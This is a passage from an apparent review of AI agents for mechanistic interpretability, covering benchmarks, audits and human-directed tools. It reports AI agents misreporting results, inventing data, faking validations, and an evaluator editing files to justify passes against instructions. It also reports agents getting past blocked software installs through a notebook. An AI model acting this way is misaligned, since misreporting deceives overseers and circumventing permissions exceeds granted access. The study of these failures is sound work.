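| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
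| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| API cost for all 84 circuits | $77 | $148 | $34 | Self-hosted |

HyVE's highest figures, 79% for tags and 83% for tasks, overstate how well it works. In this benchmark, every attention head is either an "aggregator" (32 cases) or a "router" (11), and every MLP is a "mapper" (72), a "combiner" (33) or an "indicator" (15). Someone who called every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right 64% of the time without running an experiment, only three points below Qwen's 67%.

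The task score has a different weakness because HyVE sees examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with its account of the components. A model might work out from the examples alone that a circuit counts the letter "x". To measure how much studying the components contributed, one would have to give the same models only the examples.

The quality of the component descriptions is therefore the most informative measure. A partly correct description scores 0.5, and the best average was only 0.59. For instance, one description of the attention head in the "x" circuit was right that the head computes a running fraction, but wrong that it attends mainly to the "x" tokens, since it attends equally to all the tokens so far. Two human raters checked a sample of the outputs, and their scores agreed well with the judges'.

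### Good hypotheses, weak tests

Khan and colleagues looked for the stage at which HyVE went wrong, using 17 components from ten tasks. One of the researchers rated, from 0 to 2, how well each hypothesis fitted the observations behind it. Two human raters scored how well each planned experiment would test its hypothesis:

| Model | Hypothesis fits the observations | Plan tests the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
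| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The three proprietary models nearly always proposed explanations consistent with what they had seen, but their tests were weaker. For the attention head in the "x" circuit, one plan was to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the running fraction changed. This would show whether the head matters, but not whether it attends to all the tokens or mainly to "x", so it couldn't catch the mistake in the description above.

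GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but almost half of its code produced an error. Common faults included arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of the supplied functions, and positions off by one because of the marker at the start of each text. HyVE allows three hypotheses per component, and GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved at that limit than either of the other proprietary models. Claude's code nearly always ran, but it often tested only part of the hypothesis.

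The ranking of the plans is tentative because the sample is small and the raters agreed only moderately about what counts as a good test. The coding errors are easier to measure, and better tools could reduce them. Haklay and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving their agent ready-made functions, which also limited the experiments it could run.

Khan and colleagues did not compare HyVE with a true one-shot baseline, so their results don't show whether its loop justifies the extra work. Their nearest comparison was a version of HyVE without the validation stage, in which the model still chose what to observe. They also compared HyVE with Claude Code, a less constrained agent, on 31 tasks. A closer equivalent of the experiment by Haklay and colleagues would use code to run the same observations and patches on every component, then have the model read the results once.

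### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark's circuits average only about two components each, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Other researchers had linked these components to sums of the form A + B + C. The paper on this circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models that HyVE used, so it is unlikely to have been in their training data.

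Five of the components are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Khan and colleagues worked out the role of each component by hand, using 99 sums that Llama answered correctly. Switching off head 16.21, which carries A, cut accuracy from 100% to 19%. Khan and colleagues deliberately kept four components that look important but are not. According to the logit lens, one late MLP strongly promotes the correct answer, but removing it left accuracy at 100%.

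Three people rated HyVE's descriptions of the ten components:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark by a narrow margin, but it did by far the worst on this larger circuit. It often treated a component's association with the answer as proof that the component helped produce it. Success on small, tidy circuits seems to be a poor guide to success on a larger one, although ten components from a single circuit are too few to establish how the models would rank in general.

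A follow-up experiment helped clarify the role of head 16.1. Claude first proposed that this head was a main carrier of C, but switching it off had no effect on accuracy, and HyVE rejected the hypothesis. Claude then suggested that the head was a backup. It switched off 16.1 together with the two stronger carriers of C, and accuracy fell significantly further than when only those two were off. In the researchers' own tests, switching off the two stronger heads reduced accuracy to 41%, and switching off 16.1 as well reduced it to 12%.

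A one-shot explanation based on switching off each head separately would probably have described head 16.1 as unimportant. A fixed pipeline could test combinations of heads, but ten components already have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and these numbers grow quickly in larger circuits. Here the model used an early result to choose which combination to try. This is the clearest case in either study where it helped to choose the next experiment after seeing the last one.

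### Who decides what in the two studies

HyVE is a staged loop, although Khan and colleagues call it an agent. Code fixes the order of the stages, allows up to five attempts at running code in a stage, and ends the search after three hypotheses. Within a stage, the model has more freedom than in SAGE because it can write its own experiments in Python, whereas the model in SAGE can only write texts. Haklay and colleagues' agent could observe and patch in any order, but only through its four tools.

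| Decision | One-shot system (Haklay and colleagues) | Agent (Haklay and colleagues) | HyVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | People supply the circuit | People supply the circuit | People supply the circuit |
| Which experiment to run | Code | The agent, which must include patching | Code sets the stage, the model designs the experiment |
| What to do after a result | No follow-up | The agent | The model judges the hypothesis, code selects the next stage |
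| When to stop | Code, after one pass | The agent | The model accepts a hypothesis, or code reaches the limit |
| Whether to accept the conclusion | Any reader | The agent, then any reader | The model, then any reader |

In every column, people have already found the circuit, so the systems start with the components that matter and don't have to search the whole model for them.

### Circuits made of features

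Researchers can also trace circuits through features instead of whole heads and MLPs. The result is an attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to a particular output and how they influenced each other. These graphs are hard to read until someone groups related features into supernodes.

This sorting may not need an agent. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model the feature descriptions and had it form the groups. On automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The researchers also used 100 prompts about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state's capital. The pipeline found a group for this step in 97 of them.

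Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick interesting ones for people to review. *ADAG* (2026) describes a more elaborate fixed pipeline, which traces the circuit, groups features statistically by their influences, and has a language model explain the groups and check the explanations. It measures the quality of each step separately, so a researcher can see which step failed.

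*Circuit Oracle* uses agents instead. A user asks a question, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and the agents follow connections through the graph to find an answer. On three safety-related tasks, the system did as well as or better than specialised methods that did not use the graph. This is good evidence that the graphs contain useful information, but showing that the agents' freedom helped would require a comparison with a fixed pipeline that reads the same graphs.

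## Agents left to search and experiment on their own

In both circuit studies, people had already picked out the components that mattered. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves that search to the agent. Given a concept such as Portuguese, weather forecasts or tax filing, the agent has to find the one feature among 131,072 that represents it best. The features come from published sparse autoencoders for layers 9 and 20 of the target model, Gemma-2-9B-IT.

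The agent has a single tool for studying the target model. It can send up to 64 texts at a time and request either the features they activate most strongly or how strongly they activate particular features. The tool returns activations and each feature's rank in the dictionary. The agent decides which texts to write, which features to compare and when to submit an answer, with no limit except an hour per task. People still choose the concept, the layer and the tool, and the agent cannot steer with a feature or look inside the model in any other way. Even so, this setup is more open-ended than SAGE, InterpAgent or HyVE.

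*Mechanist* (2026) gives the system more freedom to choose what to investigate. A person supplies only a topic, and the system proposes its own hypotheses and tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. But it has less freedom in how it proceeds, because its four agents work through the stages in a fixed order.

### Three scores for one feature

The benchmark has 20 tasks, each with an expert reference feature. Code measures the submitted feature's activation on texts that express the concept (positive texts), on near misses such as an English sentence about Portuguese, and on unrelated texts. The activation on a text is the average of its three highest token activations.

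The first score measures how prominent the feature is:

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Here r_f is the submitted feature's average rank in the dictionary on the positive texts, and r_exp is the expert feature's. Rank 1 is the most active feature, and equal ranks give a score of 100. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with an average rank of 642.6, against 13.0 for the expert's. Its score was 100 × 26 / 655.6, or 3.97. That rank is still within the most active 0.5% of the dictionary, so the scoring is harsh on features less prominent than the expert's.

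The second score, which Tan and colleagues call "Activation", measures selectivity:

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 · AUROC − 1)

AUROC is the probability that a random positive text activates the feature more strongly than a random near miss or unrelated text, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 100 and guessing scores 0.

For the third, the target model answers 20 ordinary instructions while code steers it with the feature:

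Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 4 on how much of the concept it contains. T_f is the average rating when steering with the feature, T_base without steering, and T_random when steering with a random direction of the same length. The overall score is the average of all three.

### Good detectors, weak steering

Each of ten agents attempted every task three times:

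| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
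| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The top three are within a point of each other, which is less than the normal variation between runs for two of them. The best agents nearly matched the expert features on selectivity, but none got much more than half the expert's steering score.

Agents that searched more did not reliably do better. Kimi K3 came first with about five tool calls and 39 texts per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 21 calls and came sixth, and Sol wrote 115 texts and came seventh.

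Tan and colleagues compared the agents with one another and with the expert features, but not with a fixed pipeline. Such a pipeline could be a simple script that sends the tool a batch of Portuguese texts and a batch of controls, then picks the feature that differs most between them. InterpAgent's FeatureFinder already does something similar. Without this baseline, the benchmark shows which agents search well, but not whether the task needs an agent.

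### Where the steering gap comes from

The agents had to choose their features without seeing any steering results, and a feature's activations are a poor guide to how well it steers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that most features in the first half of Gemma 2's layers have almost no direct effect on the output, and both of the benchmark's layers are in that half. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering towards it. But the expert features came from the same two layers, so better choices were available.

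Choosing the expert features for their steering could have given them an unfair advantage. The only steering preset that Tan and colleagues name is the Neuronpedia one that supplied the "cat" feature, and it probably contributes little to the gap because every agent got the same steering result on that task. They describe choosing the other features by their activations, and they checked them on texts that the benchmark later used for scoring. This would have helped the expert features more on selectivity than on steering, which makes the agents' near parity on selectivity more impressive.

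Steering strength also differed. The expert features used a strength fixed in advance. For any other feature, code tried several strengths on five prompts and looked for one that left all five answers coherent. This tuning could have helped the agents, but the coherence requirement could also have limited their features to weaker steering. On the real-estate task, two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94, compared with the expert's 39. With those features, however, 32.5% and 52.5% of the target model's answers were broken or severely repetitive, so five prompts were evidently too few to find a strength that reliably kept answers coherent.

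If we count only each agent's best steering result from three runs of each task, Grok's average rises from 31.5 to 46.0, which closes more than half of its gap to the expert. Grok often found a better feature in one run than in another, but had no way to recognise it. Claude Opus 5 came across the expert's feature in 57 of its 60 runs but submitted it in only 25. In another 27, it tested the feature and chose a different one.

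Much of the gap therefore probably comes from making agents choose based on activations alone. A steering tool might help, but only if the agents used it, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rarely used the one it had.

### The search for Portuguese

Sol, for example, used this freedom to widen its search for a Portuguese feature in layer 9. It first asked for the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages. The feature it eventually submitted, 49,607, was not on any of those lists. Sol later asked for the top 500 on a larger set of texts, and reported that this feature appeared on nine of the twelve Portuguese lists.

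It then compared three candidates on six new texts:

| Sol's text | Feature 41,424 (expert's) | Feature 68,458 | Feature 49,607 (Sol's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English text about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
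| Galician translation of the passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

Feature 68,458 responded strongly to one Portuguese text and not at all to another. Three other agents submitted it anyway, and it scored zero on steering. The expert's feature responded to both texts, but even more strongly to English sentences about Portuguese. Sol's choice responded less strongly but more selectively. In a last round, Sol extended "Obrigado" ("thank you") into a long sentence in four steps, and the activation rose from 1.01 to 8.48. A list of Portuguese words reached only 2.58, which suggests that the feature responds more to connected Portuguese than to isolated words.

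Four agents' scores on this task differed widely:

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (submitted the expert's feature) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 13.9 |

Sol's feature was slightly better than the expert's at steering the target model to write in Portuguese. When asked for a four-line poem, the model wrote four lines of Portuguese with Sol's feature and six with the expert's. Sol lost 31 points overall because of the rank score.

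The expert's perfect selectivity also depends on which texts the benchmark includes. On those texts, the feature's weakest activation on Portuguese was 14.4 and its strongest on a control was 13.0. Adding either Sol's English text or Opus 4.8's French passage about Brazil as a control would have reversed that order. The French passage activated the feature at 45.58. Kimi's English control, about Portugal's beaches and wine, produced no activation, so Kimi had less reason to reject the feature.

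Opus 5 ran a good experiment but misread the result. It wrote the same story about a trip to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature with activations of 3.81, 1.19 and 4.50 respectively, highest on the English version. It handled a similar problem well on the cat task, where one candidate feature responded to sentences about cats (32.92) but also to "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54). Opus 5 concluded that this feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

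GLM-5.2 made a mistake similar to the Portuguese one when it searched for a clinical symptoms feature. It wrote a patient history with no symptoms as a control, and the feature activated on it at 70.25. GLM-5.2 dismissed this activation as negligible in its report and submitted the feature. When code steered the target model with the feature, the model introduced itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

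### Checking the report against the code

SAEScientist-Bench can catch such mistakes because each answer is a single feature number, which code can test. But most open-ended research ends in a written argument. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent to check these arguments against the code and data behind them.

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code. It expects a plan, the code and data, a guide to the code, and a final report, and it marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a fail. The checks fall into three groups:

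- **Coherence:** do the code and results match the plan, and do they justify the conclusions?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run correctly, and can a fresh session of the model repeat the experiment from the plan and code?
- **Generalisability:** does the finding hold for at least one new example or another model?

The session that repeats the experiment has no access to the original report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of up to 5%. The whole evaluation runs three times, and an item must pass every time.

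Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, of which half replicated known results and half answered open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. People had written the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates exaggerate the problem, since one failed item in one of three runs was enough to count as a failure. The human projects passed 78.9% of the checks, only slightly more than the agents' replications (75.0%) and open-ended projects (75.7%). The clearest difference was in statistics, where 60% of the human projects and none of the agents' passed the check for error bars or significance tests.

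Some of the agents' errors were serious. In a replication of the indirect-object circuit, the agent wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though the isolated circuit had −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name in the agent's own test, meaning it slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent remembered the published result, as Claude did in the study by Haklay and colleagues. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

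In a third project, on acronyms, the human reviewer found nothing wrong, and only a rerun exposed the problem. The agent had reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, and the agent had not said so in its report.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on an early version of MechEvalAgent, Chenhao Tan (2025) described a "validation" whose code only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list. HyVE's plans often tested too little, but this check could not fail for any component on the list. In other cases, agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, but their code contained no such experiment.

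### Can the checker be trusted?

Three of the researchers reviewed the same projects by hand, with one reviewer per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of the checks, but most items pass, so high agreement is easy to reach. If each problem corresponds to one failed item, MechEvalAgent disagreed with the reviewers on 71 items, while a checker that passed everything would have disagreed on 87. The better evidence is that it caught 77% of the problems the reviewers found, and that they rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5. But the reviewers were among the paper's authors, so an independent rating would be more convincing.

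Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Both restricted versions erred mainly by failing too many items, rather than by being too easily persuaded by a plausible account.

The full version, by contrast, tended to be too lenient. In early runs it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It was also reluctant to give negative feedback when the checklist was ambiguous.

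People caught some errors it missed. One agent had reported a value of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to a whole multilingual task, when it came only from the translation part. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, suggest that this kind of error is common. They studied a benchmark of open problems in physics, chemistry and other fields, where only 21 of 135 agent-written papers had passed an integrity check. In a sample of 256 numerical claims, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed values.

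### Why a free-form record is harder to check

A fixed pipeline applies the same steps to every feature, so a reviewer can check the code once and then sample the results. The reviewer can also easily see where the number attached to a feature came from. An open-ended agent may run dozens of experiments, change its method halfway and report only some of the results, so the reviewer has to work out for each run which experiment supports which claim.

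Bai and colleagues' human reviewers took an average of 1.0 hour to review an agent's replication of a known result and 2.3 hours to review an open-ended project, where they first had to understand a hypothesis and method that the agent had devised. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for either. In *MechEvalAgent*, a post about the system, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) point out that agents also leave very different records, from polished papers to scattered scripts, and propose a standard format for comparing them. They want the format to include failed attempts, which human papers usually leave out, because these show whether the agent revised its conclusions when the evidence went against them.

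Checking an agent's experiment requires both reading its code and rerunning it. If the agent has typed a result directly into the code, a rerun will reproduce the number, and only a reader will notice that nothing was calculated. But a reader can't tell whether code that looks sound produces the reported result without running it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, therefore combine the two in an auditing system called ReAgent. They began with 188 agent-made projects and set 92 aside as unverifiable, 79 of them because the data or trained models were unavailable.

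Even the detailed logs of SAEScientist-Bench have a gap of this kind. They contain Sol's request for the 500 most active features, but not the tool's response. Sol's own report is the only evidence that feature 49,607 appeared on nine of the twelve Portuguese lists.

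## Tools in which a person directs the investigation

The reviewers in the study by Bai and colleagues saw each project only after it was finished. With a human-directed tool, a person sees each result as it arrives and chooses what to do next. This should make mistakes easier to catch early, but the investigation can go only as fast as the person.

These tools differ in how much the assistant does. In Monitor, the assistant points out unusual activity inside the target model. In KnowThyself, the assistant selects a ready-made method and runs it. At the company Goodfire, the assistant writes and runs experiments while a researcher watches.

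### Monitor: from a wrong answer to a group of neurons

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released Monitor in October 2024. Users could chat with Llama 3.1 8B, see which neurons were active and suppress some of them.

Monitor depended on neuron descriptions from a fixed pipeline. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, fine-tuned a small model to write these descriptions and released one for every neuron in Llama. They report that the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Monitor's assistant grouped active neurons with related descriptions and pointed out groups that seemed out of place.

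In the best-known example of Transluce's Monitor, Llama said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, and Monitor showed active groups of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. This suggested an explanation, because 9/11 comes after 9/8 in a calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the user suppressed these neurons, Llama gave the right answer. Monitor saved the user from searching through many neuron labels, but the user still had to recognise the error, decide that the Bible was irrelevant to it and choose which neurons to suppress.

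A reader described a similar case in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's announcement on the forum LessWrong. Llama had counted no r's in "berry". Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two.

One corrected answer is weak evidence for the explanation. If Llama was already close to answering "two", suppressing some unrelated neurons might have had the same effect. A better test would use many other words and compare the rupee neurons with an equal number of random ones. A person with an interactive tool can easily skip this test, because the problem already seems solved.

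### KnowThyself: a chat window for fixed modules

Monitor is built around neurons. Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *KnowThyself*, describe a chat window that offers several methods to people who don't want to write code. The user uploads a target model and asks a question, and the system handles it in four stages:

1. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, rewrites the question and works out what it requires.
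2. A router turns the question and a description of each module into vectors, then picks the module with the most similar description.
3. The module runs its analysis. If the user has not supplied a necessary input, Gemma writes one.
4. Gemma explains the result, which the user can also explore in an interactive chart.

There are four modules. One draws attention patterns, and another analyses the activations of individual layers and heads. A third looks up research papers to support an explanation, and the last runs standard tests for toxic or biased output.

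In the developers' example, a user asks how Llama 2 attends to other words when it processes "she". The user gives no sentence, so Gemma writes "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." A module then computes the attention pattern. When the user asks whether the model shows gender bias, Gemma classifies this as a new task, and the router sends it to the bias module. Gemma chooses one of the module's three tests, such as "regard", which measures how favourably the model writes about different groups of people.

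Prasai and colleagues call the modules "agents", but each one runs a fixed method. The user decides what to ask and whether to follow up, while the system makes other choices that can change the answer. In the sentence about Maria, for example, "she" can refer to only one person, and a sentence with two women would be a harder test. A model might also score well on regard and badly on toxicity. A user who knew enough to question these choices would probably need less help from KnowThyself.

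The attention pattern also doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the words it attends to. Activation patching could test this, but Prasai and colleagues don't include it in the analyses they describe. They report no user study and no test of how often the router picks the right module, though they list better routing between overlapping modules as future work.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, in which experts in a field such as medicine would question a model, receive explanations in terms they know and order specific corrections, without having to understand how the model works. The paper is a research agenda of eight open questions, and there is no working tool yet.

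### Goodfire's shared notebook

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and services, describes its several months of work with an agent called Scribe in *You and Your Research Agent*. The account gives selected examples and no success rate, so it shows what the agent can do but not how often. It was written when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were current, and newer models may have fewer of the weaknesses it describes.

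Scribe works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code, results and written notes. The researcher and the agent discuss a plan, the agent runs a few blocks of code, and they look at the results together before going on. The notebook keeps the target model in memory, so after an error the agent can correct one block and rerun it without reloading the model.

The notebook also leaves a clearer record, because each result appears beside the code that produced it. When Goodfire's agents wrote separate scripts, they tended to create a new file for every change, filling the project with confusingly named near-duplicates.

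In Goodfire's most open-ended example, researchers gave Scribe the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and asked it to find interesting features. It found several, including one that activates on ribosomal RNA genes. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already published the same feature. The match is a useful check on the agent's work, although its language model might have seen the published result during training.

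The other examples are narrower. Scribe steered an image generator using the difference between the generator's activations for smiling and frowning faces. It also located neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi. In a test run, it found a direction that could help researchers reduce unwanted memorisation in an image model by removing weights.

Goodfire also values the agents' general knowledge. A machine-learning specialist might not see why Evo 2 behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent would recognize these as stop codons, which mark where a protein ends. Researchers can also give the same question to several agents, which usually try different approaches. Goodfire treats agreement between them as a form of replication. But agents that run on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between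 independent teams.

### Optimistic agents and their critics

A programming agent can run a set of tests to see whether its code works. A research agent usually has no equivalent, so it must judge for itself when an experiment is complete and whether the result is right. Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic, and describes three ways in which this showed:

- **Shortcuts.** An agent that could not download a dataset might invent data and plot the trend it expected to see.
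- **Favourable reporting.** An agent might emphasise the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result, or describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal".
- **False breakthroughs.** An agent might accept 100% accuracy at face value when the real cause was a bug.

The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a classifier that always answered "positive" would score 0.67, so a score of 0.5 can be worse than doing no analysis.

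Goodfire uses other language models as critics. A critic can review a finished experiment, watch for shortcuts while the agent works or discuss the session with the researcher. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. People still check the results, and Goodfire calls this checking the main bottleneck.

Goodfire is not very worried about the backlog of unreviewed experiments. It argues that unreviewed software can make further programming difficult, whereas an unreviewed experiment does not stop researchers from working on related questions. This is true only if nobody relies on the unreviewed result. Goodfire also says that researchers often start several follow-up experiments at once after an initial success. If a bug caused that success, all the follow-up work could be wasted.

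The notebook also created a security problem. Goodfire saw agents whose attempts to install software were blocked by permissions install it through the notebook, which the block did not cover. The company therefore recommends extra security checks or an isolated environment.

### What Silico leaves to its agents

Goodfire first built Scribe to work alongside a researcher and later made a version that could run experiments unsupervised. The company now sells a research platform called Silico. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises an agent that plans experiments, runs them and returns the results.

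Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that users can ask a broad question and let the agents work on it for a day or two. The agents divide up the problem, run experiments and test their findings before reporting back. Users can inspect the code and redirect the agents at any point. Balsam wants users to feel like the head of a laboratory with a hundred graduate students.

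Silico costs $1,000 a month, which Balsam says should pay for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. That is roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. He thinks people still have to ask good questions, tell acceptable answers from excellent ones and know when to abandon a line of work. He warns that even a brilliant model can miss a detail that invalidates its result.

Balsam also says that Silico has much better research judgement than a general-purpose coding agent, because Goodfire's researchers wrote its instructions and tools by hand. He calls the difference qualitative and hopes to measure it in future. As evidence, he cites a one-day company hackathon whose results included state-of-the-art classifiers for biological risks in protein models. He calls the hackathon work "totally autonomous research steered by humans", which doesn't make clear how much the humans did. He also considers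 Goodfire's staff the most skilled people in the world at this work, so it is hard to say how much Silico contributed without a comparison in which the same staff used ordinary tools.

With its autonomous mode switched on, Silico is closer to an open-ended agent than to a human-directed tool:

| Decision | Monitor | KnowThyself | Scribe in a shared notebook | Silico in autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
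| What to study | The person | The person | The person | The person asks a question, the agents divide it up |
| Which experiment to run | The person chooses which neurons to suppress | The router picks a module, Gemma fills in missing inputs | The person and the agent | The agents |
| What to do after a result | The person | The person | The person and the agent | The agents, unless the person steps in |
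| When to stop | The person | The person | The person | The agents, within the user's budget |
| Whether to accept the conclusion | The person | The person | The person, sometimes with a critic model | The agents, then the person |

### What PatchLens measured

The most useful evidence for human-directed tools would come from a controlled experiment in which people look for a known fact about a target model, half of them with an assistant and half without. Neither Prasai and colleagues nor Goodfire reports such an experiment.

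The closest study, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), looked at what beginners learn from using interpretability methods. It tested a website that lets people without a technical background use the logit lens and activation patching on large models. The website has no language-model assistant, and its tasks, hints and explanations are all written in advance.

PatchLens displays a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word decoded by the logit lens at that position. A user might enter two unfinished sentences, one about the Eiffel Tower's city and one about the Colosseum's, then drag a cell from the first grid to the second. If the second completion changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activations in that cell contained information that can determine the city. In Llama 3.1 70B, this happens with a cell in layer 20.

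Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Afterwards, the participants took a multiple-choice test on how such models produce text:

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
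| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The difference in test scores was −1.22 points (95% confidence interval: −2.78 to 0.34). The study therefore does not show that either tool taught more, although it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher despite their lower scores, which could be due to overconfidence or chance.

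The difference in prompts is much clearer, but it partly reflects the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial encourages people to try their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example on the screen. About a third of the PatchLens group reported trouble operating the interface, while nearly half of the Transformer Explainer group reported trouble with technical terms or missing background knowledge.

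None of these measures shows whether people discovered anything true about the target model. *ChainBuddy* (2024) comes closer in one respect, because it compared the same people working with and without a chat assistant. The assistant helped them set up tests of language models' behaviour and reduced their effort. But the study was about usability and did not examine models' internals.

A study of discovery would also need to show that the tools help more than reading the target model's answers. Anthropic made this comparison in 2026 with language models as the users. These models predicted a target model's behaviour from a transcript, and some could also use one of three tools to read the target's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing tests, but none improved on the transcript alone. People might use such tools better or worse than language models do.

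### What a person adds

Most of the evidence for a person's contribution comes from small studies and anecdotes, and the contribution is easiest to see in the choice of question. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a code notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting with their own prompts. One, curious about gender stereotypes, entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several places before the last layer, where the top prediction was "co", probably the start of "copilot".

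The tool's designers did not have to anticipate that question. But the same student did not know how to generalize from the result, and the workshop did not compare the students' questions with an agent's. Goodfire reports that language models often suggest surprisingly good follow-up experiments once they have an initial result. People may therefore matter more for asking the first question than for asking later ones.

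People can also question results that look odd. Bai and colleagues' reviewers caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed, but MechEvalAgent also reported many that the reviewers had not listed, so a person's suspicion is useful but not enough.

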